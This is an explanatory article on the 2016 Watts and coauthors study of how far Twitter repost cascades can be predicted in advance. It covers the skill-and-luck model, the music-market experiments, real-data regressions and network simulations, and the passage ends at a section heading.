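# The 2016 study by Duncan Watts and coauthors on the limits to predicting Twitter cascades

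## The question and the model of skill and luck

When someone posts a link on a social network, some of the people who see it may repost it to their own followers, and some of those may repost it again. Researchers call this chain of reposts an information cascade, and its size is the total number of reposts. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* is a study, based on data from Twitter (now X), of how well anyone could forecast that size. Travis Martin, then a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wrote it with Jake Hofman, Amit Sharma, Ashton Anderson and Duncan Watts of Microsoft Research for the World Wide Web conference in Montréal in April 2016.

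Almost all cascades are tiny. In the study's sample of posts from February 2015, fewer than 3% reached ten or more reposts, and a typical post from someone with about 100 followers got none. A very small number spread extremely widely. Scientific citations, company sizes and personal wealth have the same lopsided distribution, so forecasting success in any of these areas mostly means identifying the few very large cases among many small ones.

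Forecasts of Twitter cascades often fail, and Martin and colleagues wanted to know why. The forecaster may have too little data or a poor model, in which case more effort should help, or spreading may be partly random. Astronomers can predict when a comet will return, but a gambler who knows everything about a fair die can still only say that each face has a one in six chance. Since either explanation could produce a bad forecast, a low score alone can't show which one applies. In slides for a talk on the study, Martin and colleagues define "unpredictable" as "imperfect prediction with perfect model".

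Knowing the upper limit on predictive accuracy helps researchers decide where to put their effort. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, point out that improving the best existing method is worthwhile if its accuracy is far below the limit, but that there is little to gain if it is already close, even when its accuracy is low. Hofman, Sharma and Watts, in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017), make a related point about explanation. Where outcomes are largely random, nobody should expect a full account of why one item succeeded and a similar one did not. They also called working out the limit for a given social system an open problem, except in some special cases.

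### Forecasting in advance, and peeking

Martin and colleagues study only ex-ante prediction, meaning forecasts that use only information available before the cascade began, such as what the post links to, who posted it, and how many followers that person has. Many other researchers allow "peeking", where the forecaster watches the first few reposts or the first few hours before estimating the final size.

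Peeking, which means using an item's early success to predict its later success, usually gives much better forecasts. It works because of cumulative advantage, the tendency of things that do well early to keep doing well because more people come across them. But the forecast amounts to "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today", as Watts and his coauthors put it. For example, a film's opening weekend is a very good guide to its total takings, and a studio can use it to adjust advertising, but it can't help anyone decide which film to make. Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Predictability of Popularity*, found that most of the predictive power of peeking comes from how fast an item reaches its first few adopters, which doesn't explain why people adopted it so fast.

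Watts and his coauthors exclude predictions that use a cascade's early spread because only a forecast made in advance can tell a writer or marketer which properties of an item go with success while there is still time to change them. The argument is fair, but a forecast made in advance does not necessarily explain success either, since a property can predict success without causing it. For example, one input to their own models is the average number of reposts that a user's earlier posts received. That figure is available in advance, but a user's past success is not much of an explanation for their future success.

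### The model

The authors take the words "skill" and "luck" from Michael Mauboussin's book *The Success Equation* (2012) and use both very broadly. Skill is every stable property of an item, its sender and its context that affects success. Luck is the randomness that is independent of those properties. The model then has one line:

s = f(q) + ε

Here s is the success of an item, q is its skill, and f is the rule that turns skill into expected success. The last term, ε, is luck, which is noise that averages to zero and is uncorrelated with skill.

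Now imagine a forecaster who knows the exact skill of every item and also knows the rule f. The best this forecaster can do is to predict, for each item, the average success of all items with the same skill. What remains is the spread of outcomes around that average, and the authors express it as a fraction of the total spread:

F = E[Var(S|Q)] / Var(S)

F is the share of the variation in success that remains once skill is known. Its denominator, Var(S), is the variance of success over all items, or the average squared distance from the overall mean. Its numerator is the variance of success among items of the same skill, measured around their own mean and then averaged over all skill levels.

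The link to forecasting runs through R², a standard score that compares a forecaster's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the overall mean. A perfect forecaster scores 1 and the person who always guesses the mean scores 0. The fully informed forecaster's only errors are the deviations within each skill level, which are the top of the fraction F. So for that forecaster

R² = 1 − F

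and this is the ceiling, the highest R² that any ex-ante forecast could reach.

Suppose, for example, that half of all posts are of quality A and get either 0 or 4 reposts, with equal chance. The other half are of quality B and get either 4 or 8, also with equal chance. The overall mean is 4 and the four equally likely outcomes are 0, 4, 4 and 8, so the total variance is (16 + 0 + 0 + 16)/4 = 8. Within quality A the mean is 2 and every post differs from it by 2, so the variance is 4. Within quality B the mean is 6 and the variance is also 4. F is therefore 4/8, and no forecast made in advance can exceed an R² of 0.5, however much data the forecaster collects about A and B.

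This ceiling applies only to forecasts made before a cascade starts. A forecaster who can watch the cascade begin can easily beat it, because once a post of quality A has a single repost, it is clearly going to reach 4.

The authors call the two ends of the scale the "skill world" and the "luck world". In the skill world, items of equal skill have nearly equal success, so F is close to 0 and a perfect model would score close to 1. In the luck world, success varies almost as much among items of equal skill as among items in general, so F is close to 1 and even a perfect model does hardly better than always guessing the mean. Both worlds can produce the same lopsided distribution of success, so the distribution alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Mauboussin places tennis and athletics near the skill end and roulette at the luck end, with business, investing and team sports somewhere between.

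The ceiling describes a whole collection of items and depends on which items it contains. If every post in the example were of quality A, knowing the quality would not help predict reposts, and the ceiling would fall to 0. If posts of quality B got 8 or 12 reposts instead of 4 or 8, the total variance would rise to 20 while the variance within each quality stayed at 4, so the ceiling would rise to 0.8. In both cases, luck still moves each post up or down by two reposts. An R² of 0.5 therefore does not mean that each post owes half its success to luck.

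Watts and his coauthors chose R² over other scores partly because it has no units, so one can compare Twitter with quite different domains. It also needs no threshold for what counts as "viral", and a researcher who does use a threshold can often improve the score just by moving it. They acknowledge that R² is sensitive to outliers. Because it squares the errors, missing one post by 10,000 reposts adds as much to the total error as missing a million posts by 10 each. Twitter's cascade sizes are so skewed that a few giant cascades can account for much of the score.

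### The music experiment

Nothing so far shows that luck plays any part in real success, since the equations also hold if there is no luck and F is 0. Real markets run only once, so F can't be measured directly in them. That would require releasing the same item many times, to the same kind of audience and from the same starting point, to see how much its success varies.

Watts had already helped to build an artificial music market that ran in eight parallel copies. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, recruited 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, to visit a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and download it. The software assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of bands and songs. It split the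 rest at random among eight separate "worlds". Download counts in each world started at zero, and visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

There were two experiments, each with about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first, which ran from October to December 2004, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, which ran until March 2005, the worlds with download counts listed the songs from most to least popular, which made other people's choices much more noticeable. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to the current top song in the first experiment and almost a 50% chance in the second.

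Success became more unequal when people could see one another's choices. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and approaches 1 when one song has all of them. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds of the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. Every world was more unequal than the independent group in the same experiment.

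The differences between worlds are the result that bears on luck. Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the gaps. Some gap would appear even if nobody influenced anybody, since each world of the first experiment had only about 17 downloads per song, and counts that small vary by chance. The researchers therefore split the independent group in half at random, a thousand times, and measured the gap between the halves. In both experiments, the gaps between worlds were reliably larger than the gaps between halves. The gaps between worlds were also about 50% larger in the second experiment than in the first, although that difference narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p of about 0.06) and the two experiments drew somewhat different participants. Quality, measured by a song's popularity in the independent group, still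 mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

A later experiment suggests that songs can become popular because people believe they already are. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) describes a music market in which researchers showed 12,207 participants the songs' popularity rankings in reverse. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the reversed ranking did not become real for the market as a whole.

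This is good evidence that identical items can differ in success when people see what others choose, which in the model means that the variance within a skill level is above zero. It does not establish an upper limit on how well success on Twitter can be predicted, because the size of the effect depends on the experiment's design. Salganik and colleagues expected more songs, or a larger font for the download counts, to make success less predictable. Their visitors chose from a fixed menu and saw anonymous totals, whereas people on Twitter mostly see what the accounts they follow have posted, and a post that reaches one very popular user can immediately spread widely. The researchers suspected that social influence is far stronger in real markets than in their experiment, which would suggest more luck, but they had not measured it. Salganik and Watts call the ratio of signal to noise in real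 cultural markets "an open question".

### Where skill ends and luck begins

A difficulty with the model is that if skill covers anything stable, including context, the amount of luck depends on what one decides to hold fixed.

"Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad and one of the 48 songs, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment. Salganik and Watts then repeated that experiment with 2,930 new participants, who were older and more international, and the ballad came sixth in one world and fifth in the other. Someone who treats the audience as part of the context will see a song with low skill among teenagers and higher skill among adults, and will attribute less of the difference to chance than someone who ignores the audience.

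The same thing can happen in the example with posts A and B. Suppose each post gets its higher number of reposts when one well-connected follower is online, and its lower number otherwise. For the same posts, the ceiling is 0.5 for a forecaster who cannot know when the follower is online and 1 for a forecaster who knows the follower's daily habits.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, encountered the problem in research on children's school grades. They use "irreducible error" for the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. They stress that its size depends on the choice of data and outcome, so changing the task can reduce it but a better algorithm cannot. One boy in their study, Charles, had grades far below what the best algorithm predicted from information gathered up to the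 age of nine. During the term in question, he had been attending his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. To a forecaster six years earlier this was bad luck, but his mother could send him back upstairs once she noticed.

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) distinguish errors caused by missing knowledge from those caused by inherent randomness. They argue that nobody can tell how much of the remaining error is of each kind, because nobody knows what data will become collectable or how good algorithms will get. In their view, researchers can only say how predictable something is with current data and technology, and should say even that tentatively.

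This seems right as an objection to any unqualified claim that cascades are some percentage luck. It also counts against the 2006 paper, in which Salganik and colleagues write of limits that hold "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". The eight worlds contained different people, arriving in a different order. A forecaster who knew each visitor's tastes and time of arrival might have foreseen some of what looked like chance.

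A more modest claim about the limits of prediction still holds. Ex-ante prediction uses only what someone could know before the post goes out. One can then ask how high R² could go for a forecaster who knows everything about the post, its sender and the network at that moment, but not what each of thousands of strangers will do next. That question has a definite answer in principle, although the limit would not apply to a being with complete knowledge of the universe.

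The question is harder to answer because nobody can observe skill directly and nobody knows the rule f. Martin and colleagues fitted increasingly rich models to real Twitter posts to see whether R² would stop rising. A real model should perform worse than the ideal one, so its R² on new posts is a lower bound on the highest achievable R². They also simulated cascades on an artificial network, where they could set the skill of every item.

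## How well real Twitter cascades could be predicted in advance

### The 2011 study

Watts and Hofman had already tried to forecast Twitter cascades in *Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011). They followed 74 million postings of links by 1.6 million people over two months in late 2009. They counted a posting as a repost if the user followed someone who had already posted the same link. The size of a cascade was the number of users in the tree of reposts, including the user who started it, so a link that nobody passed on had size 1. The average size was 1.14.

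The researchers used each person's first month on record to predict the logarithm of the average size of the cascades that person started in the second month. They knew the person's number of followers, number of accounts followed, tweeting frequency, and join date, and how far the person's earlier links had spread. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 to 100 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so a few giant cascades have less effect on the score.

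Their model was a regression tree, which sorts people into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts each group's average for everyone in it. Only two kinds of information ended up in the tree, a person's number of followers and the average number of reposts their earlier links had received from direct followers. In a version with twelve groups, people in the top group had at least about 1,870 followers and an average of at least 6.2 such reposts. The model predicted about 8.7 reposts per link for them.

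For the group averages, R² was 0.98. For individual users it was 0.34.

Both figures are correct because one measures how well the forecasts match group averages and the other how well they match individual posts. In the earlier example with posts A and B, a forecaster who predicts 2 reposts for every A and 6 for every B gets both group averages right, so R² for the averages is 1. But the forecast for each post is still off by 2, so R² for the posts is only 0.5. Averaging cancels out the errors within a group. On Twitter these errors were large because big cascades are so rare that even most people with many followers and a good record didn't produce them.

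Martin and colleagues take the 0.98 as a sign that chance causes at least part of the remaining error. This is weak evidence, since accurate averages only show that a model is well calibrated, meaning that its forecasts are right on average. Such a model can still leave out something important. Someone who predicts 4 reposts for every post in the example is also right on average, but misses the difference between A and B, which accounts for half of the variation.

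Bakshy and colleagues also tested whether information about the content would improve predictions. They drew 1,000 links, 100 from each of ten size ranges so that large cascades would be well represented, and paid online workers to rate them. After they removed spam, dead links and foreign-language pages, 795 remained, with an average of 11 ratings each. Workers recorded how interesting a page was, how positive it made them feel, whether they would share it, and what it was about. Links rated as more interesting or more positive spread further on average. But the ratings did not improve a forecast that already used the seed user's followers and record, and R² was 0.31.

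The model that included content had far fewer examples to learn from, and it predicted single posts, which vary more than a person's average, so the drop from 0.34 to 0.31 does not mean that content information hurts prediction. The sample of 795 links may also be too small to reveal a modest effect of content.

### The 2016 test

Martin and colleagues began with every tweet from February 2015 that contained a link, and counted retweets until the end of March to include late ones. A Microsoft classifier removed likely spam, which left 1.47 billion tweets. They then kept only links to websites that ranked in the top 400 for retweets and for number of tweeters in both October 2014 and February 2015. That left 129 sites, of which 100 were in English, including the New York Times, YouTube, Instagram and Amazon. The final set had 852 million tweets by 51 million users.

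The forecaster's information fell into a few groups:

- **Basic content:** the website, the time of the tweet, a spam score, and a subject category such as sports or technology.
- **Basic user information:** the numbers of followers, accounts followed and past tweets, and the age of the account.
- **Topics:** one of 100 topics for each user and each tweet, and how well the two matched. The researchers worked out a user's topic from the titles of the Twitter Lists that other people had put the user on, and a tweet's topic from the title of the linked page.
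- **Past success:** the average number of retweets for the last 200 tweets containing the same link, and for the user's own last 200 tweets.

The record of a link's past success stopped at the beginning of January, so a news story from February had no record at all.

The researchers tried linear regression, regression trees and random forests. Random forests gave the best results throughout. A random forest averages the forecasts of many trees, each trained on a different sample of the data. The researchers trained it on tweets up to February 20 and tested it on the last week of the month. Splitting the data by date is a strength of the study, because a real forecaster also has to learn from the past.

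Content alone was a very poor predictor, with R² well below 0.05 even when the link's past success was included. Basic user information brought R² close to 0.2, and adding topics hardly changed that. Adding the user's past success raised it to 0.42 on all tweets, and to 0.48 on the 183 million tweets for which every piece of information was available. Content and topic matching added no noticeable improvement, and the user's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the information combined.

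The smaller set contained about a fifth of the tweets but 72% of the retweets, roughly 7 per tweet compared with 2 in the full set. The extra information can't explain much of the rise from 0.42 to 0.48, since past success alone came close to the best score on both sets. The more likely reason is that well-documented, popular users were easier to forecast.

### From a plateau to a ceiling

The best model left more than half of the variation unexplained, and adding information had stopped helping. Martin and colleagues conclude that much of the rest probably comes from randomness in how posts spread. They admit that better information, cleverer ways of combining it or another kind of model might predict better. In their talk slides, they also point to agreement with earlier work and between different models, but add, "Can't rule everything out".

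The argument is somewhat convincing. A person's past success reflects many things that a forecaster can't measure separately, such as how devoted their followers are and how well they usually write. If average past success captures all of that, it isn't surprising that follower counts and topics improve predictions only a little.

Past success is averaged over 200 tweets, so it can't distinguish one tweet from the next. A newspaper that posts fifty links in a day gets nearly the same forecast for each, even though some will do far better than others. Telling whether that difference comes from luck or from the links themselves requires content information that describes individual posts well.

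The 2016 model described posts crudely, by website, subject category and a topic based on the page title. It didn't use the wording of the tweet or the text or pictures on the page. The talk slides list a 2014 result by Tan, Lee and Pang that suggests wording matters. Given two tweets from the same person with the same link, their method picked the more successful one 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the 2016 model left out something useful, but not how much better content information would raise R².

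The human ratings from 2011 are a partial answer to this objection, since people can judge whether a page is interesting and their judgments didn't improve the predictions. But the raters were paid strangers rather than the followers who would decide whether to repost, and they rated the linked page instead of the tweet.

The random forest was also fairly small, with ten trees, each at most eleven splits deep. A single tree could therefore sort hundreds of millions of tweets into no more than 2,048 groups, which limited how much the model could learn about which content suits which audience. The agreement between models is not very reassuring either, because the other models were simpler than the random forest.

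The plateau shows that more information of the same kind was unlikely to help much. The best possible score for that set of tweets is at least 0.48, but the test doesn't show how much higher it is. Martin and colleagues therefore turned to simulation.

The 2011 and 2016 results come from different tasks and data, so the rise from 0.34 to 0.48 does not measure progress towards a ceiling, although the 2016 paper presents it as a clear improvement. The 2011 model predicted the logarithm of a user's average cascade size. The 2016 model predicted the retweets of individual tweets, and the paper mentions no logarithm. Averaging removes some of the luck, which should make the 2011 task easier. The tweets also came from different years and selections of links.

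Even the main predictor differed between the two studies. The 2011 study used reposts by a user's direct followers, which the researchers had to infer from who followed whom and who posted first, while the 2016 study used all retweets of a user's tweets. Such choices can matter a lot. In *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) ranked Twitter users by reposts received, first giving all the credit to the original poster and then inferring who had passed the post to whom. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order.

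### How the choice of score changes the answer

Researchers can get very different results from the same tweets and the same model. In their 2017 essay in *Science*, Hofman and colleagues reanalyzed the February 2015 data with one simple model, a linear forecast from the seed user's average past success. They varied only how they scored the model, which cascades they included, and which they counted as successes.

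A researcher who scored the whole data set with R² would report that 60% of the variation remained unexplained, while one who scored a subset with AUC could call the same forecasts "extremely accurate". AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't measure how large the successes are. Hofman and colleagues don't consider either choice wrong, but the two measure different things.

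Accuracy can be even more misleading. So few cascades reach ten reposts that always predicting "fewer than ten" is right more than 97% of the time, without any information about the tweets. Martin and colleagues make a similar complaint about a 2013 study by Jenders and colleagues, which reported high accuracy in predicting whether tweets would pass a given number of retweets. A naive forecast also did extremely well on that task.

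In *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals*, Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues (2026) classified 788,873 Reddit posts as viral or not, using their text, timing and community along with topics that were trending on Wikipedia. A viral post had to be in the top tenth of its community and have a score of at least 100. The AUC was 0.836, but at the cutoff the researchers chose, the model found 53% of the viral posts, and only 32% of the posts it flagged were viral. The researchers split the posts at random instead of by date because they wanted to study how posts matched current interests, not to forecast. They reported no R² and didn't forecast cascade size, so their result can't be compared with the 2016 study's R² of 0.48.

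### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

Newer models can process text and images far better than the software of 2016, so they should allow a better test of whether content matters. But none of the following attempts repeats the Twitter test.

The highest R², 0.818, comes from the best model in *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning* (Singh, Majumdar and Kumar, 2026). The researchers collected 32,456 Facebook posts by 162 furniture brands and predicted the logarithm of an engagement score, in which a comment counted as five reactions and a share as ten.

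This is not evidence that the ceiling on Twitter is above 0.8. The brands have very different audiences, and knowing only which brand had posted gave an R² of 0.688. Large, stable differences between senders make a collection of posts easier to predict, just as a wider gap between A and B raised the ceiling in the earlier example. The score also mixes several kinds of response. The paper describes an 80–20 split but does not say that the test posts came later than the training posts.

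Information about the Facebook posts raised R² by about 0.13, or roughly two fifths of the variance that the brand's identity had left unexplained. On Twitter, content had added almost nothing to predictions based on the sender's record. The Facebook result suggests that richer descriptions of posts can help distinguish a sender's successes from its failures, at least among furniture advertisements.

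Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, tested several models on Reddit and on about 64,000 discussion threads from Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter. Most of their tests use early activity in the thread, but one uses only the first post and its context. In that test, their best model on Bluesky had an R² of 0.498 for the number of likes and 0.210 for the number of posts in the thread. Its inputs included the author's follower count, but not how the author's earlier posts had done.

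The 0.498 is almost identical to the 2016 result only by coincidence, since it measures likes on a logarithmic scale and the researchers deliberately included more large threads than a random sample would contain. The thread sizes count replies, not reposts. Early data did improve the predictions. R² for thread size rose to 0.552 when the model had data from the first 20 minutes, although that test left out threads that had already ended.

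Sahu and colleagues also tried language models, with and without extra training on the task. All made larger errors than the specialised model, including when they saw only the first post. Asking a language model for a number without giving it any examples worked worst.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the Buzz*, found that language models were more useful for describing hashtags than for predicting their popularity directly. The researchers predicted the logarithm of views for 7,532 hashtags that had trended on Weibo, a Chinese network, and tested their models on the most recent fifth. Language models that gave a number directly, after seeing a few examples, had rank correlations of 0.017 to 0.079 with the true order, which is close to guessing. Conventional models reached 0.274 to 0.332. When a conventional model used a language model's description of a hashtag's likely audience,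 topic and timing, the correlation rose to as much as 0.387.

The paper gives no R², and views of hashtags are quite different from reposts of tweets. All the hashtags had already trended, so the test left out the easy task of telling popular hashtags from completely unknown ones. The language models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and a small version of Llama 3, all well behind the best models of late 2026, so their poor scores are weak evidence of what current models could do with the 2016 tweets.

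### Repeating the test

Even in 2016, outsiders could not have repeated the study's test exactly, because the spam scores and subject categories came from Microsoft's own software. A close copy would also need every public tweet with a link from a full month, and a record of each user's earlier retweets. Twitter ended free access to its API in 2023, so collecting this data is now much harder for researchers without a large budget or the company's help.

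The 2016 test needed only the total number of reposts, which doesn't depend on who passed a post to whom. DeVerna and colleagues note that X and Bluesky conceal this information by crediting every repost to the original poster, but that is not the main obstacle to prediction.

Bluesky may be the most practical place for a similar test. The public collection that Sahu and colleagues used has about 235 million posts by 4 million users and records reposts as well as replies. Someone could forecast reposts from an author's record and the full text of each post, split the data by date, and report R² on the original scale. This would show whether modern content models can exceed the plateau, although on a different network.

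Even with full access to X, researchers could not recreate the conditions of 2015. At least half of what people see in its "For You" feed now comes from accounts they don't follow, according to DeVerna and colleagues. A post's reach therefore depends much more on the platform's recommendations than it did then, so a new R² could differ from 0.48 even if the forecasting methods were no better.

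## The ceiling in simulated cascades

Martin and colleagues simulated cascades on an artificial network because nobody can release the same post on Twitter repeatedly from the same starting point to see how much its success varies. In the simulation, they could set how infectious each item was and restart it from the same seed user as often as they liked, with nothing changed between runs except chance.

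### How the simulation works

The simulated network has 7 million users, about as many as the Twitter test had with complete data. The number of connections per user follows a power law with an exponent of 2.05, chosen to fit the real follower counts. At this exponent, users with a given number of connections are about four times as common as users with twice that number, so most people have small audiences and a few hubs have enormous ones.

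Items spread like a disease. A cascade starts with one seed user. In each round, everyone who shared the item in the previous round gets one chance to pass it to each contact who hasn't shared it yet, and every attempt has the same probability of success. The cascade ends when a round produces no new shares.

An item's quality is a single number, its reproduction number (R0), which is the average number of further people each sharer passes it on to. The researchers used 800 evenly spaced values of R0 and 10,000 seed users, whose popularity matched that of the people who start cascades on Twitter. They ran each of the 8 million combinations 1,000 times, for a total of 8 billion cascades. They could then weight the cascades differently to calculate the ceiling for different mixes of items.

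They calculated the ceiling as

R² = 1 − Var(S|R0,u) / Var(S)

where S is the size of a cascade and u is its seed user. The top of the fraction is the variance among runs of the same item from the same seed user, averaged over all combinations. The bottom is the variance among all cascades. This is the earlier formula for skill and luck, with R0 and the seed user together making up skill.

### Identical items and varied items

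In the simplest case, every item has the same R0, and the ceiling is about 0.965 when R0 is very low. It falls to 0.93 when R0 is between 0.2 and 0.3, where the average simulated cascade is about as large as the average real one.

Because the items are identical, all of the 0.93 comes from knowing the seed user. Suppose half of all seed users have 100 followers, half have 10,000, and each follower has a 1% chance of reposting. If we count only these direct reposts, the two groups average 1 and 100 reposts per cascade. The variance between the groups is about 2,450 and the average variance within them is about 50, so R² is 0.98. If every seed user had 100 followers instead, R² would be 0, although each cascade would be just as random as before.

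The ceiling of 0.93 therefore reflects how unequal people's audiences are as well as how random spreading is. On Twitter, follower counts and other basic information about the user gave an R² of only about 0.2, so a simulation in which all posts are equally appealing and cascade size depends almost entirely on the sender does not describe Twitter well.

Martin and colleagues then let R0 vary between items. When R0 averaged 0.2 and its standard deviation was 15% of that, so that most items lay between about 0.17 and 0.23, the ceiling fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact R0 of every item. The simulation therefore gives a range of ceilings for Twitter, depending on how much posts differ.

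### Why variety can lower the ceiling

This differs from the earlier example with posts A and B, where a wider gap in quality raised the ceiling because luck moved every post by the same two reposts. When items spread from person to person, luck has a much larger effect on the more infectious ones.

A simpler model than the one in the study makes this easier to see. In a Poisson branching process, each person who shares an item passes it on to a random number of new people, with an average of R0, and there are no hubs. Let m be the average size of a cascade, counting the seed user. Each person the seed user reaches starts a cascade that also has average size m, so m = 1 + R0·m, which gives m = 1/(1 − R0). Similar reasoning for the variance v of cascade size gives v = R0·v + R0·m², so v = R0/(1 − R0)³.

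| R0 | Average size | Variance due to luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 900 |

Suppose half of the items have an R0 of 0.2 and half have an R0 of 0.9. A forecaster who knows each item's R0 can predict the variance that comes from the difference between the two groups' average cascade sizes, which is about 19. The unpredictable variance due to luck averages about 450, so the forecaster's R² is only about 0.04.

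In this simplified model, variety raises R² slightly, since R² would be 0 if all items and all seed users were alike. In the simulated network, however, seed users vary so much that most of the variation is already predictable, so adding variation that is nearly all luck lowers R².

The branching process explains the direction of the change but not its size. Moving from identical items at 0.2 to an even mix of 0.17 and 0.23 raises the average variance due to luck only from 0.39 to 0.40, far too little to lower R² from 0.93 to 0.60. Martin and colleagues think R² probably falls because more infectious items have larger and more variable cascades. Hubs probably make this effect much stronger. Goel, Anderson and colleagues explain in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016) that a typical user in such a network is only a few steps from a hub, and that a hub can revive a cascade that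 would otherwise die out. Whether a cascade reaches a hub depends largely on chance.

The average cascade size also suggests that hubs are important. If each person passed an item on to an average of 0.2 or 0.3 others, the average size would be 1.25 to 1.43, but Martin and colleagues report about 3. This is probably because R0 is defined here as it is in the work of Goel and colleagues, as the average number of connections in the whole network multiplied by the chance of passing the item on. The people in a cascade have more connections than average, partly because popular users start more than their share of cascades, so on average they pass the item on to more than R0 others.

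### When the forecaster misjudges an item

Real forecasters have to estimate R0. Martin and colleagues tested the effect of estimation errors by adding a random error to the forecaster's R0, while the cascades still spread according to the true value. For a true R0 of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error grew from 20% to 30% of R0.

This result is hard to interpret because Martin and colleagues say that all items in the test have the same R0. A forecaster who knew that could ignore the noisy estimates and still get an R² of about 0.93, however large the errors were. Their formula, taken literally, gives the same answer. It groups cascades by estimated R0 instead of true R0, but if the true R0 is always 0.3, the estimate doesn't help predict how a cascade will turn out.

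The numbers make sense if the forecaster takes every estimate at face value. Given an estimate of 0.39, the forecaster would predict the average size of cascades with an R0 of 0.39, which would be much too high. The researchers may instead have pooled cascades with different true values of R0 that happened to have the same estimate, but then the items would not be identical. The paper doesn't explain how the forecaster turns an estimate into a prediction, or whether the forecaster knows that the items are all alike.

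If the first reading is correct, R² falls because the forecasts rely too heavily on bad estimates, and a good forecaster could do better. Suppose R0 varies by 15% between items and estimates are typically off by 30%. If both follow bell curves, the best guess moves only a fifth of the way from the average R0 towards the estimate, since 15²/(15² + 30²) = 0.2. Statistical models fitted to past cascades give less weight to unreliable information in much the same way. Poor estimates still reduce accuracy when items differ, but a careful forecaster never does worse than someone who ignores the estimates.

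Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are probably close to the R² of 0.48 that they reached with real tweets. That conclusion depends heavily on how much variety and error one assumes, neither of which they measured on Twitter. The simulated results seem compatible with a ceiling anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.93.

### What the model leaves out

Martin and colleagues call their model "a dramatic simplification of reality". It omits, among other things, clustering (the tendency of a person's contacts to know each other), limited attention, and contagion that needs repeated exposure. They expect more realistic models to change the numbers but not the general pattern.

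Clustering may not matter much. *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits* (Lerman, 2016) reviews simulations on the follower network of Digg, a site for sharing news. Simulated cascades on the real network were somewhat smaller than on a random network in which each user kept the same number of connections, but still far larger than actual cascades on Digg.

Attention made a much bigger difference. The standard model gives people a new chance to share an item each time another contact shares it. When researchers gave each person only one chance, the simulated cascades were about a tenth as large, similar to the real ones.

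It isn't clear whether limited attention would raise or lower the ceiling. Lerman reports that people who follow many accounts are less likely to repost any given item, since newer posts quickly push it down their feeds. If many of these people also have large audiences, cascades would reach hubs less often than in the simulation, which might reduce the role of luck. But limited attention also adds luck. In one experiment, items at the top of a list received three to five times as much attention as items far down, and someone writing a post can't know where it will be in each follower's feed when that follower looks.

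Forecasts could be more sensitive to small errors when some people need repeated exposure before they share. *Heterogeneous Update Processes Shape Information Cascades in Social Networks* (2025) describes simulations in which some people share an item after any exposure and others only once enough of their contacts have shared it. On random networks with intermediate thresholds, a cascade needs a minimum proportion of people who share after any exposure. The simulations measured the size of cascades, not their predictability, but a forecaster who slightly overestimated that proportion could predict a large cascade and see none.

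There is also some doubt about which settings best describe Twitter. Goel and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2016 study, fitted the same kind of model to roughly a billion Twitter cascades. Their best fit had an R0 of about 0.5 and a power-law exponent of 2.3. About one cascade in a thousand reached at least 100 adoptions in this model, as on Twitter, but the model didn't reproduce the variety of shapes on Twitter, where cascades of the same size range from a single large broadcast to long chains of person-to-person sharing. A model can therefore get the sizes roughly right and still be wrong about how items spread, which determines how much luck affects the outcome.

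### The largest cascades

R² is sensitive to outliers, which also affects the simulated ceiling. In the mix of items with R0 of 0.2 and 0.9, the more infectious half accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance due to luck. Martin and colleagues suggest that a score based on absolute errors, or a different task such as predicting which cascades will be most popular, might have a different limit.

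The ceiling may depend on the size of the network, so a network of 7 million users need not have the same ceiling as the whole of Twitter. In *Self-reinforcing cascades*, Hébert-Dufresne, Lovato and colleagues (2024) cite data in which the frequency of reposting cascades of size s falls roughly as 1/s^2.3. With any exponent of 3 or less, the variance keeps growing as larger cascades become possible, so R² has no fixed value in an unlimited population.

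Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues propose a model that could produce power-law distributions of cascade sizes. An item gains one unit of strength when it reaches a receptive person and loses one when it reaches an unreceptive person. It stops spreading along a path when its strength falls to zero or nobody is left to tell. Standard models produce these distributions only at an exact tipping point and with an exponent of 1.5, whereas this model produces them under a wide range of conditions and with various exponents.

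Early luck would presumably matter a lot in such a cascade, because a few receptive people at the start make the item stronger for everyone after them. But Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues did not measure predictability. They also expect the model to fit ordinary reposts, which are copies, less well than content that changes as it spreads.

### Typical reach and single cascades

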